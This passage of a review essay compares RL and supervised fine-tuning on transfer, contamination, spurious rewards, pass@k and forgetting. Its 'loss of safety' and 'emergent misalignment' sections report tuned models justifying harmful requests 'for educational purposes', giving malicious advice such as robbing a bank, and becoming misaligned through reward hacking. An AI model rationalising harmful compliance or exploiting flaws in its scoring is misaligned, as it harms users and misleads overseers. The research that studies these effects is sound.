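| Non-reasoning | 38.2 | 113.7 | 36.9 |

RL moved the model least in every group, and Huan and colleagues think this is why it transfers better. The non-reasoning row fits that explanation poorly. There, RL and SFT on thinking solutions moved the model almost equally far, but the average score was 53.2 for RL and 21.1 for SFT. SFT on direct solutions moved the model three times as far but harmed performance less than SFT on thinking solutions did.

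The methods differ more clearly in their token probabilities. On IFEval, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on direct solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it was 0.084 and 0.372. Huan and colleagues also checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token that the tuned models wrote. For the resignation email, 14 tokens changed rank under RL, including "Write" and the brackets that the prompt asked for. Under SFT, 158 tokens changed rank, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT answer was much longer, so the counts exaggerate the difference, but the words show that the model used a style of mathematical reasoning in an unrelated task. Later work tests whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in general.

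### Test questions the model has already seen

RL's gains in mathematics and elsewhere count as transfer only if the model learned something during training that it could then apply. It may instead have known the test answers already. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems exactly on LiveMathBench, which is newer than MATH-500. It completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly and none from AIME 2025.

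Wu, Zhang and colleagues report similar signs of contamination in the Qwen3 models, the family that Huan and colleagues trained. Huan and colleagues' mathematics group includes both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. All their fine-tuned models share the same base, so contamination does not readily explain why SFT and RL gave different results. But it makes the size of the mathematics gains less trustworthy, and every transferability index depends on those gains.

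The chat template can also inflate gains, and may have done so for Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The template lowers Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500, and much of the model's apparent improvement under RL only restores the score it had without the template.

### Rewards with no information in them

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of RL's gain depends on the reward being correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

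| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect was mostly limited to Qwen models, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. It was also much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training cutoff. On that test, the false and weak rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

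Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before RL, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on those answers and 28.0% on the others. Training with false rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, whose code was less reliable, from 41.6% to 22.2%.

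Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits even though the resulting GRPO advantages average to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far training pushes a token's probability from its value at sampling. Below the lower limit, clipping removes the downward push from negative advantages but leaves the upward push from positive ones, so random rewards on average push the probability back up. Above the upper limit, the reverse happens. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token sampled at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and is pushed back from both. For a token sampled at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. The probabilities of tokens the model already prefers therefore tend to rise. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, though some runs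 still improved or worsened by chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues agree that the clip plays a role but think it strengthens the model's memory of the test answers. They generated new arithmetic problems of five and ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards, with partial credit for close answers, improved performance steadily. Random rewards produced small, unstable changes, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

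However, memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that replaced the question with random tokens. When the prompts also included the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The training prompts contained no question to recall, so the updates seem to have strengthened a general way of answering. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that false rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) also reports gains from false rewards without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, treats the cause as unsettled because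 the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

These explanations all start from something the model could do before RL, so Huan and colleagues' results can be read in two ways. RL on mathematics may have improved the programming score by teaching the model a method that carries over, or by making it more likely to use a good way of answering that it already had. A third run with random rewards would help to distinguish the two, but the study did not include one.

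### Counting what a model can solve at all

Researchers have tried to distinguish new abilities from existing ones by giving a model many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

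| Attempts | Original model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

RL looks far better with one attempt and clearly worse with 256. In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k for a problem as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

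Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with images. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On new problems of the same kind, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Of the 30 questions in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and a released RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23. They conclude that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach and adds no new ones. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a milder version of the crossover, and Fu and Liu's models showed it on long SCAN sequences.

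Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a related objection, that base models can reach correct answers through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues manually checked the solutions to the hardest problems. Among primary-school problems that each model rarely solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the RL model for 23 out of 25. For AIME 2024 the figures were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore does not seem to explain the result, although the AIME sample is tiny.

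SFT did better by this measure. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by SFT from the solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored above its base model at every number of attempts. SFT gave the small model solutions from the larger one, whereas RL could draw only on what the small model itself produced. This nearly reverses the slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises, but it depends on having a stronger teacher, and the comparison covers only mathematics.

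### When RL does reach new problems

Pass@256 can fall overall even when a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, including some on a benchmark outside the training set, but it no longer solved others that the base model had. Some of the gains may be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second experiment is more convincing, because training only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

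GRPO's sampling helps explain the losses. When the model rarely solves a problem, most groups of rollouts contain no correct answer, so most rounds of training don't reinforce the rare solution, while updates from easier problems keep changing the model. Consistent with this, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that its modified method helps mostly by preserving the model's ability to solve problems that the base model could solve only sometimes.

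The lost solutions may still be in the model. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and found that RL changed the probabilities of a solution's opening steps 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps. The model mostly no longer began the alternative solutions but could still complete them. Interventions aimed at the opening steps, such as partly restoring the original parameters in the later layers, recovered up to 38% of the lost coverage without reducing pass@1. SFT on several solutions per problem also kept more variety.

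RL can also teach a model tasks that it never solves beforehand, if training provides a way to reach the first success. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model initially failed every attempt at a family of programming problems. Researchers first trained it with partial credit for each test its program passed. Fewer than 1% of its attempts were then full solutions, but these were enough for it to learn from, and training with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards raised pass@k to nearly 100%. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a similar result on a graph-search task after mixing easier versions of the task into the training data.

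The model's prior knowledge still matters. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tests a task that combines facts in the prompt with facts from memory. When SFT had taught the two skills separately, RL taught the model to combine them, and the RL model stayed ahead of the SFT model even at 512 attempts. When SFT had trained on the combined task directly, the SFT model caught up within 32 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also concludes from several such experiments that a model may have all the parts RL needs to build a full solution, even if it never produced one before RL.

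The latest measurements on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on primary-school arithmetic, and pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 gain is about three of the 128 problems tested, and their first checkpoint was already 200 steps into RL. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted arithmetic mistakes from the model's hidden states. These worked equally well throughout training, so RL had not measurably changed how the model represented those mistakes.

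*LUMOS* (2026) finds that RL consistently outperforms SFT in mathematics, but that SFT often does better in programming, especially when models have many attempts at each problem. These are all single-turn tasks. *KARL* (2026) reports that RL extends the range of problems search agents can solve over many turns.

Huan and colleagues did not measure pass@k, so their results cannot show whether RL on mathematics taught their model anything new about other subjects. GPQA, on which RL raised the score from 42.6 to 57.7, would be a poor test because repeated guessing on multiple-choice questions soon finds the right option. Programming would be a better one. If the base model caught up with the RL model when both had a few dozen attempts at each problem, RL would have improved only reliability. Only a gap that persisted over many attempts would show that practice in mathematics had enabled the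 model to write programs it could not write before. A user who takes the model's first answer would benefit in either case.

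## Comparisons that equalise data and training time

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the SFT models learned from a fixed set of solutions, while the RL model produced 16 new answers each time it trained on a question. RL's lead might therefore come from the amount of training. Ren and colleagues tested whether SFT transfers better with longer training and better examples, and Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many rollouts as RL had used. Both groups trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects.

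### Eight passes through the same examples

In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the model that Huan and colleagues had also trained, on solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions with its thinking mode on, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. After one pass through the data, which took 80 training steps, the model had improved a lot in mathematics and a little in programming and science, but had become worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues had found much the same pattern.

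They then continued for eight passes and tested the model along the way. The table gives percentage scores averaged over three runs, and the average answer length on GPQA, the science test.

| Step | MATH-500 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Instructions (IFEval) | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
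| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Ren and colleagues call this pattern dip and recovery. Scores were lowest at step 20, a quarter of the way through the first pass. By then the model had learned to write long answers but not to make good use of the length. Its answers averaged 23,300 tokens and the evaluation cut them off at 32,768, so many probably never reached a conclusion, which may partly explain the low scores.

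A study that stops early can therefore underestimate how well SFT transfers. Whether it has stopped too early depends on the learning rate as well as the number of passes over the data. With a fifth of the usual learning rate, the model was still below its starting scores in science and instruction-following after two passes.

With longer training, programming and science scores also recovered in several other models, but instruction-following scores did not always recover. In IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the programming score rose from 7.8% to 43.8% over the eight passes, while IFEval fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. InternLM2.5-20B also ended below its starting IFEval score. Instruction-following was among the abilities that SFT had damaged most in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Ren and colleagues deleted the model's written reasoning before scoring IFEval, so a model did not lose marks for writing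 out its reasoning when the prompt forbade it.

Training for too long can also lower scores. In one run of 16 passes with a constant learning rate, the programming score fell from 51.3% at step 320 to 30.9% at step 1,280. With a learning rate that decayed over the 16 passes, scores mostly held steady or kept improving.

To find out whether the repetition itself helped, the researchers fixed the number of steps at 640 and varied the data.

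| Examples | Passes | Batch size | Examples processed | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 20,480 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,560 | 8 | 32 | 20,480 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 163,840 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The two small-batch runs had the same amount of training, and eight passes through an eighth of the data did much better than one pass through all of it. The third run did better still, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that variety also helps. But it processed eight times as many examples as the second run, so the extra computation may explain part of its lead.

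### What the examples contain

Ren and colleagues also kept the training schedule fixed and changed the examples. One alternative dataset kept the worked solutions but removed the long reasoning that came before them. Another, NuminaMath, had human-written solutions to the same problems, often short or with missing steps. A third contained Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the number game Countdown instead of ordinary mathematics problems.

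| Training examples | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without it | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

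Training on NuminaMath made the model worse on every test in the table, including mathematics. Ren and colleagues point out that several earlier studies of SFT used this dataset, including Wu and colleagues' work on Dynamic Fine-Tuning. SFT's reputation for generalising poorly may therefore come partly from poor training examples.

They attribute the damage to the quality of the solutions, but the datasets also differ in who wrote them. A Qwen model wrote the better solutions, so a Qwen student would probably assign them a higher probability than solutions written by people. The same ranking appeared with InternLM, which comes from a different developer, so the shared model family is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models may still learn more easily from text written by any model than from text written by people.

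The most surprising result is that training on Countdown, a toy game, raised the AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%, far more than training on mathematics solutions without reasoning did. Ren and colleagues conclude that a procedure of trying an approach, checking it and going back transfers from the game to mathematics. But Countdown may only have made the model use a procedure it already had, as false rewards seem to have done in other experiments. InternLM gained less than one point on each of the two mathematics tests from the same examples.

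Smaller models benefited much less from the full reasoning examples. Over the eight passes, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA. Its answers stayed long, at about 28,000 tokens on GPQA. In one answer, it repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the length limit. Ren and colleagues' detailed results show its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rising from 22.0% to 33.7%, although they describe its gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark.

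The 14B model gave higher probabilities to the training solutions than the 1.7B model did, mainly at words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The smaller model had learned the calculations fairly well but could not predict when the reasoning would change direction. This comparison used only 11 solutions.

Most of these experiments vary only SFT and include no RL run for comparison. An appendix reports one comparison with GRPO, using the same base model, questions, batch size, length limit and number of updates. SFT scored 66.0% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 19.7%. SFT also led by 55.1% to 44.0% in programming and 63.3% to 51.2% in science. On IFEval, SFT scored 68.9%, and GRPO scored 65.9% or 69.7%, depending on how it rewarded the answer's format.

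This result does not establish that SFT is better. The SFT model learned from worked solutions written by a larger, already trained reasoning model, while GRPO used only a check of the final answer. Even without demonstrations, GRPO improved performance in programming and science. Ren and colleagues also did not equalise total computation, and they warn that GRPO's results depend heavily on the design of the reward.

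### A loss of safety

The same training that improved reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested 300 such requests and counted an attack as successful when GPT-4.1 judged that the model had fully complied. The success rate was 20.0% for Qwen3-14B-Base, 53.7% after SFT on the long reasoning examples, and 23.3% after SFT on the same solutions without the reasoning. Both training sets had the same questions and final solutions, so the mathematics cannot explain the difference between the two SFT results.

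The base model often refused directly. After SFT on long reasoning, the model tended to begin with a warning, justify the task with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. A keyword detector found this rationalisation in 6.3% of the base model's answers and 67.3% of the tuned model's. Across checkpoints, the rate of rationalisation and the success rate of attacks had a correlation of 0.98. But the detector flags any reasoning that contains more than two of its marker phrases, so longer reasoning is more likely to trigger it even if the model's tendency to justify harmful requests has not changed.

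Ren and colleagues suggest that this is itself a form of generalisation, because the model has learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treats a refusal as one more obstacle. They did not measure safety in the GRPO models, so the experiment does not show whether RL on the same questions would have had a similar effect.

### Matching the number of rollouts

Hou and colleagues compared RL directly with SFT and varied the amount of SFT data. For RL, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics questions, sampling eight rollouts per question. They tested the model on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning, medical examinations and common sense, and its average score rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

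They built the SFT datasets for the same questions in several stages:

1. **One correct rollout per question.** This is the usual way to match the methods, and it gave SFT about 15,000 examples.
2. **One correct rollout for each question that RL had solved.** This removed questions that never earned a reward during RL and left about 10,000 examples.
3. **As many correct rollouts as RL had seen.** A question that the RL run answered correctly three times contributed three correct solutions, for a total of 39,623.
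4. **As many rollouts as RL had seen, right or wrong.** This added 98,641 wrong answers, for a total of 138,264.

The second dataset was smaller than the first but led to better general reasoning. SFT came close to GRPO with the third dataset and matched it with the fourth. Hou and colleagues took the rollouts either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the model that GRPO had just trained, and this choice also mattered.

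| Source of the SFT examples | One correct rollout per question | As many rollouts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture took 70% of its examples from the GRPO-trained model in the smaller datasets and 90% in the larger ones. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL, but SFT's lead of 44.4 to 43.8 is too small to support this. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, so the gap is about one standard error of the difference. The 44.4 was also the highest score among several mixtures, and each model came from a single training run. The results support the weaker claim that SFT can match RL.

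Results were similar with a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. GRPO averaged 42.5, SFT on the GRPO-trained model's rollouts 42.1, an even mixture 42.6, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's rollouts 39.7.

Part of the gap that Hou and colleagues set out to close may come more from answer format than from reasoning. Questions in MMLU-Pro have up to ten options, so random guessing should score about 10%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after GRPO and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per question. The SFT score is so far below chance that it suggests unreadable answers, as with ACPBench in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The score after SFT also collapsed on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the same test.

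The comparison changes considerably without these two benchmarks. At one rollout per question, the average over the other ten is 37.5 for the base model, 44.7 for GRPO, 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, and 43.2 for SFT on the GRPO-trained model's solutions. SFT on the 70:30 mixture reaches 44.5, almost matching GRPO without any extra rollouts.

### Wrong answers and repeated ones

It is surprising that training on wrong answers helps SFT, because SFT makes those answers more likely, whereas RL would make them less likely. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit to most of the steps in these rollouts being sound. Qwen3-32B rated the intermediate reasoning as correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of wrong rollouts, and a second model did so in 82%.

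Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong rollouts with new correct ones changed the average from 43.7 to 43.4, so the wrong answers did no more harm than extra correct ones, at least in this dataset. The result also weakens the idea that RL generalises because it lowers the probability of failures, since SFT reached the same average while raising that probability.

The larger datasets also meant more training, so Hou and colleagues checked whether the extra computation could explain the gain. They trained on the 39,623 correct rollouts three times, which takes roughly as much computation as one pass through all 138,264. They also trained on a half, a quarter or an eighth of the rollouts, repeating them to make up for the smaller number. General reasoning was worse in each case than with the full dataset, so they conclude that the number of distinct rollouts matters more than computation.

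This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found that repeating a few examples beat a single pass through many. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Ren and colleagues' examples contained very long reasoning from another model, and 640 small batches may be too few to learn that style without repetition. Many of Hou and colleagues' examples came from a close relative of the student, so the student would need less practice to imitate them and could benefit more from variety. Neither paper tests this explanation.

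### Rare methods of solution

Hou and colleagues think extra rollouts help because they contain unusual ways of solving a problem. They asked Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each solution and identified 138, such as modular arithmetic, symmetry and proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and most were rare. The GRPO-trained model's dataset covered 101 methods with one rollout per question and 132 with eight. A method counted as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large would cover more methods almost automatically.

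A second experiment gives better evidence. It compared a model trained only on solutions that used the common methods with one trained on the full range. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods in 455 answers, of which 40 were correct. The second used them in 550 answers, of which 108 were correct. Training on the rare methods made the model a little more likely to use them and much more likely to answer correctly when it did. But these counts do not show how much of the overall gain in general reasoning came from the rare methods.

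Hou and colleagues also analyse a very small, single-attention-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each training question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer depends on a different clue in the prompt. One answer dominates the SFT examples, and the others are rare. A test prompt contains only one of the clues, so only the matching answer is correct.

RL's reward in this model is the total probability of giving any correct answer. The untrained network treats all the clues alike, so RL strengthens them equally, and RL's error on the new prompts shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$. SFT strengthens each clue according to how often its answer appears in the examples. It does as well as RL on answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the examples for their question, but its probability of success is at most one half on answers that make up $1/K$ or less.

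If $K$ is 1,000, those thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. No more than six answers can reach the higher threshold, so the theorem never guarantees that SFT matches RL on all 1,000. The theorem shows why SFT is weak on rare methods, but only the experiments support the claim that more data removes this weakness.

The theory also overstates how evenly RL strengthens correct methods in practice. It assumes that RL computes the reward over every possible answer and starts from a network with no preferences. But GRPO learns only from the answers it samples, and a real model is already more likely to use some methods than others. Yue and colleagues found that after RL, models lost solutions they had previously been able to reach, which does not fit the assumption that RL strengthens every correct method equally.

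### Where the best examples came from

In Hou and colleagues' main experiment, SFT matched GRPO only when most of its examples came from the GRPO-trained model. With a full set of rollouts from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT gained 2.9 points over the base model, while GRPO gained 10. The result therefore shows that SFT can transfer what a model has learned through RL, but not that it can replace RL, since a developer without an RL-trained model would have to run RL first to obtain the examples. Lin and colleagues' best results on changed rules have the same limitation, because they used reasoning from a model the team had trained with RL.

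The GRPO-trained model may also be a good teacher simply because it started as the same base model as the student, so its writing is probably easier for the student to imitate. An experiment could separate this effect from anything the teacher learned through RL by training the student on correct answers from the base model itself. Wu and colleagues' similar test in mathematics had mixed results, since ordinary SFT did worse than GRPO but Dynamic Fine-Tuning did better.

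Chess provides clearer evidence that RL can find something worth passing on. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on human games, then used SFT on puzzles, and finally GRPO. The reasoning in the SFT examples was a set of possible continuations sampled from one of their own pre-trained models, not from a stronger player. The model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle.

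On easy puzzles, GRPO mainly raised the probability of correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the SFT model would almost never have made, but it did the same for some wrong moves. This helps explain why the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt kept rising during RL while the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed in the larger models. Examples from a model trained this way could teach a student model moves that would almost never appear in the student's own samples.

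### Emergent misalignment

SFT can also teach a model traits that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the request presented the insecure code as educational. The apparent intention behind the flawed code therefore seems to have mattered, since the flaws alone did not produce the effect.

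This generalisation extends well beyond the training task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT only memorises. A model that had only memorised insecure code would have written insecure code and otherwise behaved as before.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After SFT on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested ideas such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. SFT on correct advice had no such effect.

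Wang and colleagues then used RL to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment increased as training went on. The SFT examples had come from a model told to give wrong answers, so they might have carried other traces of that instruction. A numerical reward would not carry such traces, yet RL produced a similar broad change. They infer that the model already had some internal representation of a malicious character, which both kinds of training could activate.

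The starting model seemed to matter more under RL than under SFT. Wang and colleagues repeated both experiments on versions of the models without safety training. These became about as misaligned as the ordinary versions under SFT, but substantially more misaligned under RL. The proposed reason is that RL strengthens what the model already produces, so there is less bad behaviour to strengthen in a model that rarely behaves badly. But the SFT experiments used GPT-4o and the RL experiments used o3-mini, so the difference between SFT and RL may partly reflect the choice of model.

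Other work has also found emergent misalignment under RL. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites cases in which it resulted from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) during a company's production training. The paper also cites a case in which the rewarded content was harmless. Emergent misalignment is therefore not unique to SFT, but these experiments do not show which method is more prone to it when the data are equivalent.

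Longer SFT can also increase this risk. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping early removed it and kept 93% of task performance on average. In a further test on medical data, stopping early avoided untruthfulness, a related problem, in 67% of cases. But in Ren and colleagues' main experiment, most of the gains in programming and science came after the first pass. A developer who keeps training to get those gains could also introduce unwanted traits, although no experiment has measured both on the same data.

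Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs seems to cause less misalignment in some settings than fine-tuning it on another model's. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on undesirable answers, with a system prompt meant to account for those answers and keep the behaviour from spreading to other prompts. When tested with the same system prompt, models trained on their own outputs gave misaligned answers about 11.7% of the time, compared with 21.8% for models trained on another model's outputs. The lower the probability a model assigned to the training text, the more misaligned it became.

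However, on-policy training does not help if the source of the feedback is misaligned. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained student models on harmless prompts with a misaligned teacher. The students became misaligned after SFT on the teacher's answers, and more so after on-policy distillation, even though distillation trained them on text they had written themselves.

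## Forgetting and changes inside the model

Emergent misalignment is an unusual way for narrow training to change unrelated behaviour. Forgetting is far more common. In several of the comparisons so far, much of RL's lead over SFT came from SFT damaging old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this damage directly and looked for something that predicts it.

### The trade-off between new and old skills

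They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on three tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. To measure forgetting, they tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming. For a fourth task, they trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, to pick up a can, and measured forgetting by how much worse it became at opening and closing drawers.

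The RL runs used GRPO for the language tasks and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, for the robot task, with no KL penalty in either case. The SFT examples came from other models: DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, GPT-4o for chemistry, and RT-1, an earlier robot model, for the robot's can task.

A method that hardly trains the model will also cause little forgetting, so comparing one RL run with one SFT run would mean little. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes. For each method, they plotted the best scores on the old benchmarks at each level of the new skill. As the new skill improved, these scores hardly fell under RL but dropped under SFT. In mathematics, even small gains under SFT came with large losses elsewhere. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some of the old abilities at first but lost them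 quickly as it approached its highest accuracy. Increasing model size did not remove the trade-off, which was the same in Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters trained with SFT on chemistry.

Some of the lost points could reflect a change in answer format. To check, the researchers gave the models random Wikipedia paragraphs and compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the original model, an RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task. SFT had therefore changed more than the answer format. This result broadly agrees with the hidden-state shifts that Huan and colleagues measured.

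### A toy task with many right answers

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. If the image shows a 6, then 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers first trained the network on this task and a second one, recognising items of clothing, using 500 images for each. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

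RL rewarded any answer of the right parity. SFT needed specific labels, so one version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another picked 0 or 4 at random for even digits, and 1 or 5 for odd ones. All of these labels are correct, so wrong examples cannot explain any forgetting.

Across about 500 results for each method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence between the original and tuned networks on the digit images. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The two labelling schemes caused different amounts of forgetting, but both fell on this curve. Changes in the network's parameters or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence gave an $R^2$ of 0.71, a weaker fit that the researchers attribute to measurement noise. A developer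 can calculate this divergence using only data from the new task.

If KL divergence is what matters, SFT should forget little when its labels keep the network close to where it started. Suppose the original network sees an even digit and gives a probability of 0.16 to each even answer and 0.04 to each odd one. The closest distribution that is always correct gives 0.2 to each even answer. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.22, compared with 1.83 for always answering 0. (These figures average over the tuned network's answers. The divergence in the other direction is infinite once the tuned network rules an answer out.)

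Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network with SFT on labels drawn from this closest distribution, and it forgot less than the RL networks did. They also trained a network with SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network, and it matched RL on both tasks. In this setting, forgetting depended on what the network learned to output, regardless of whether it was trained with SFT or RL.

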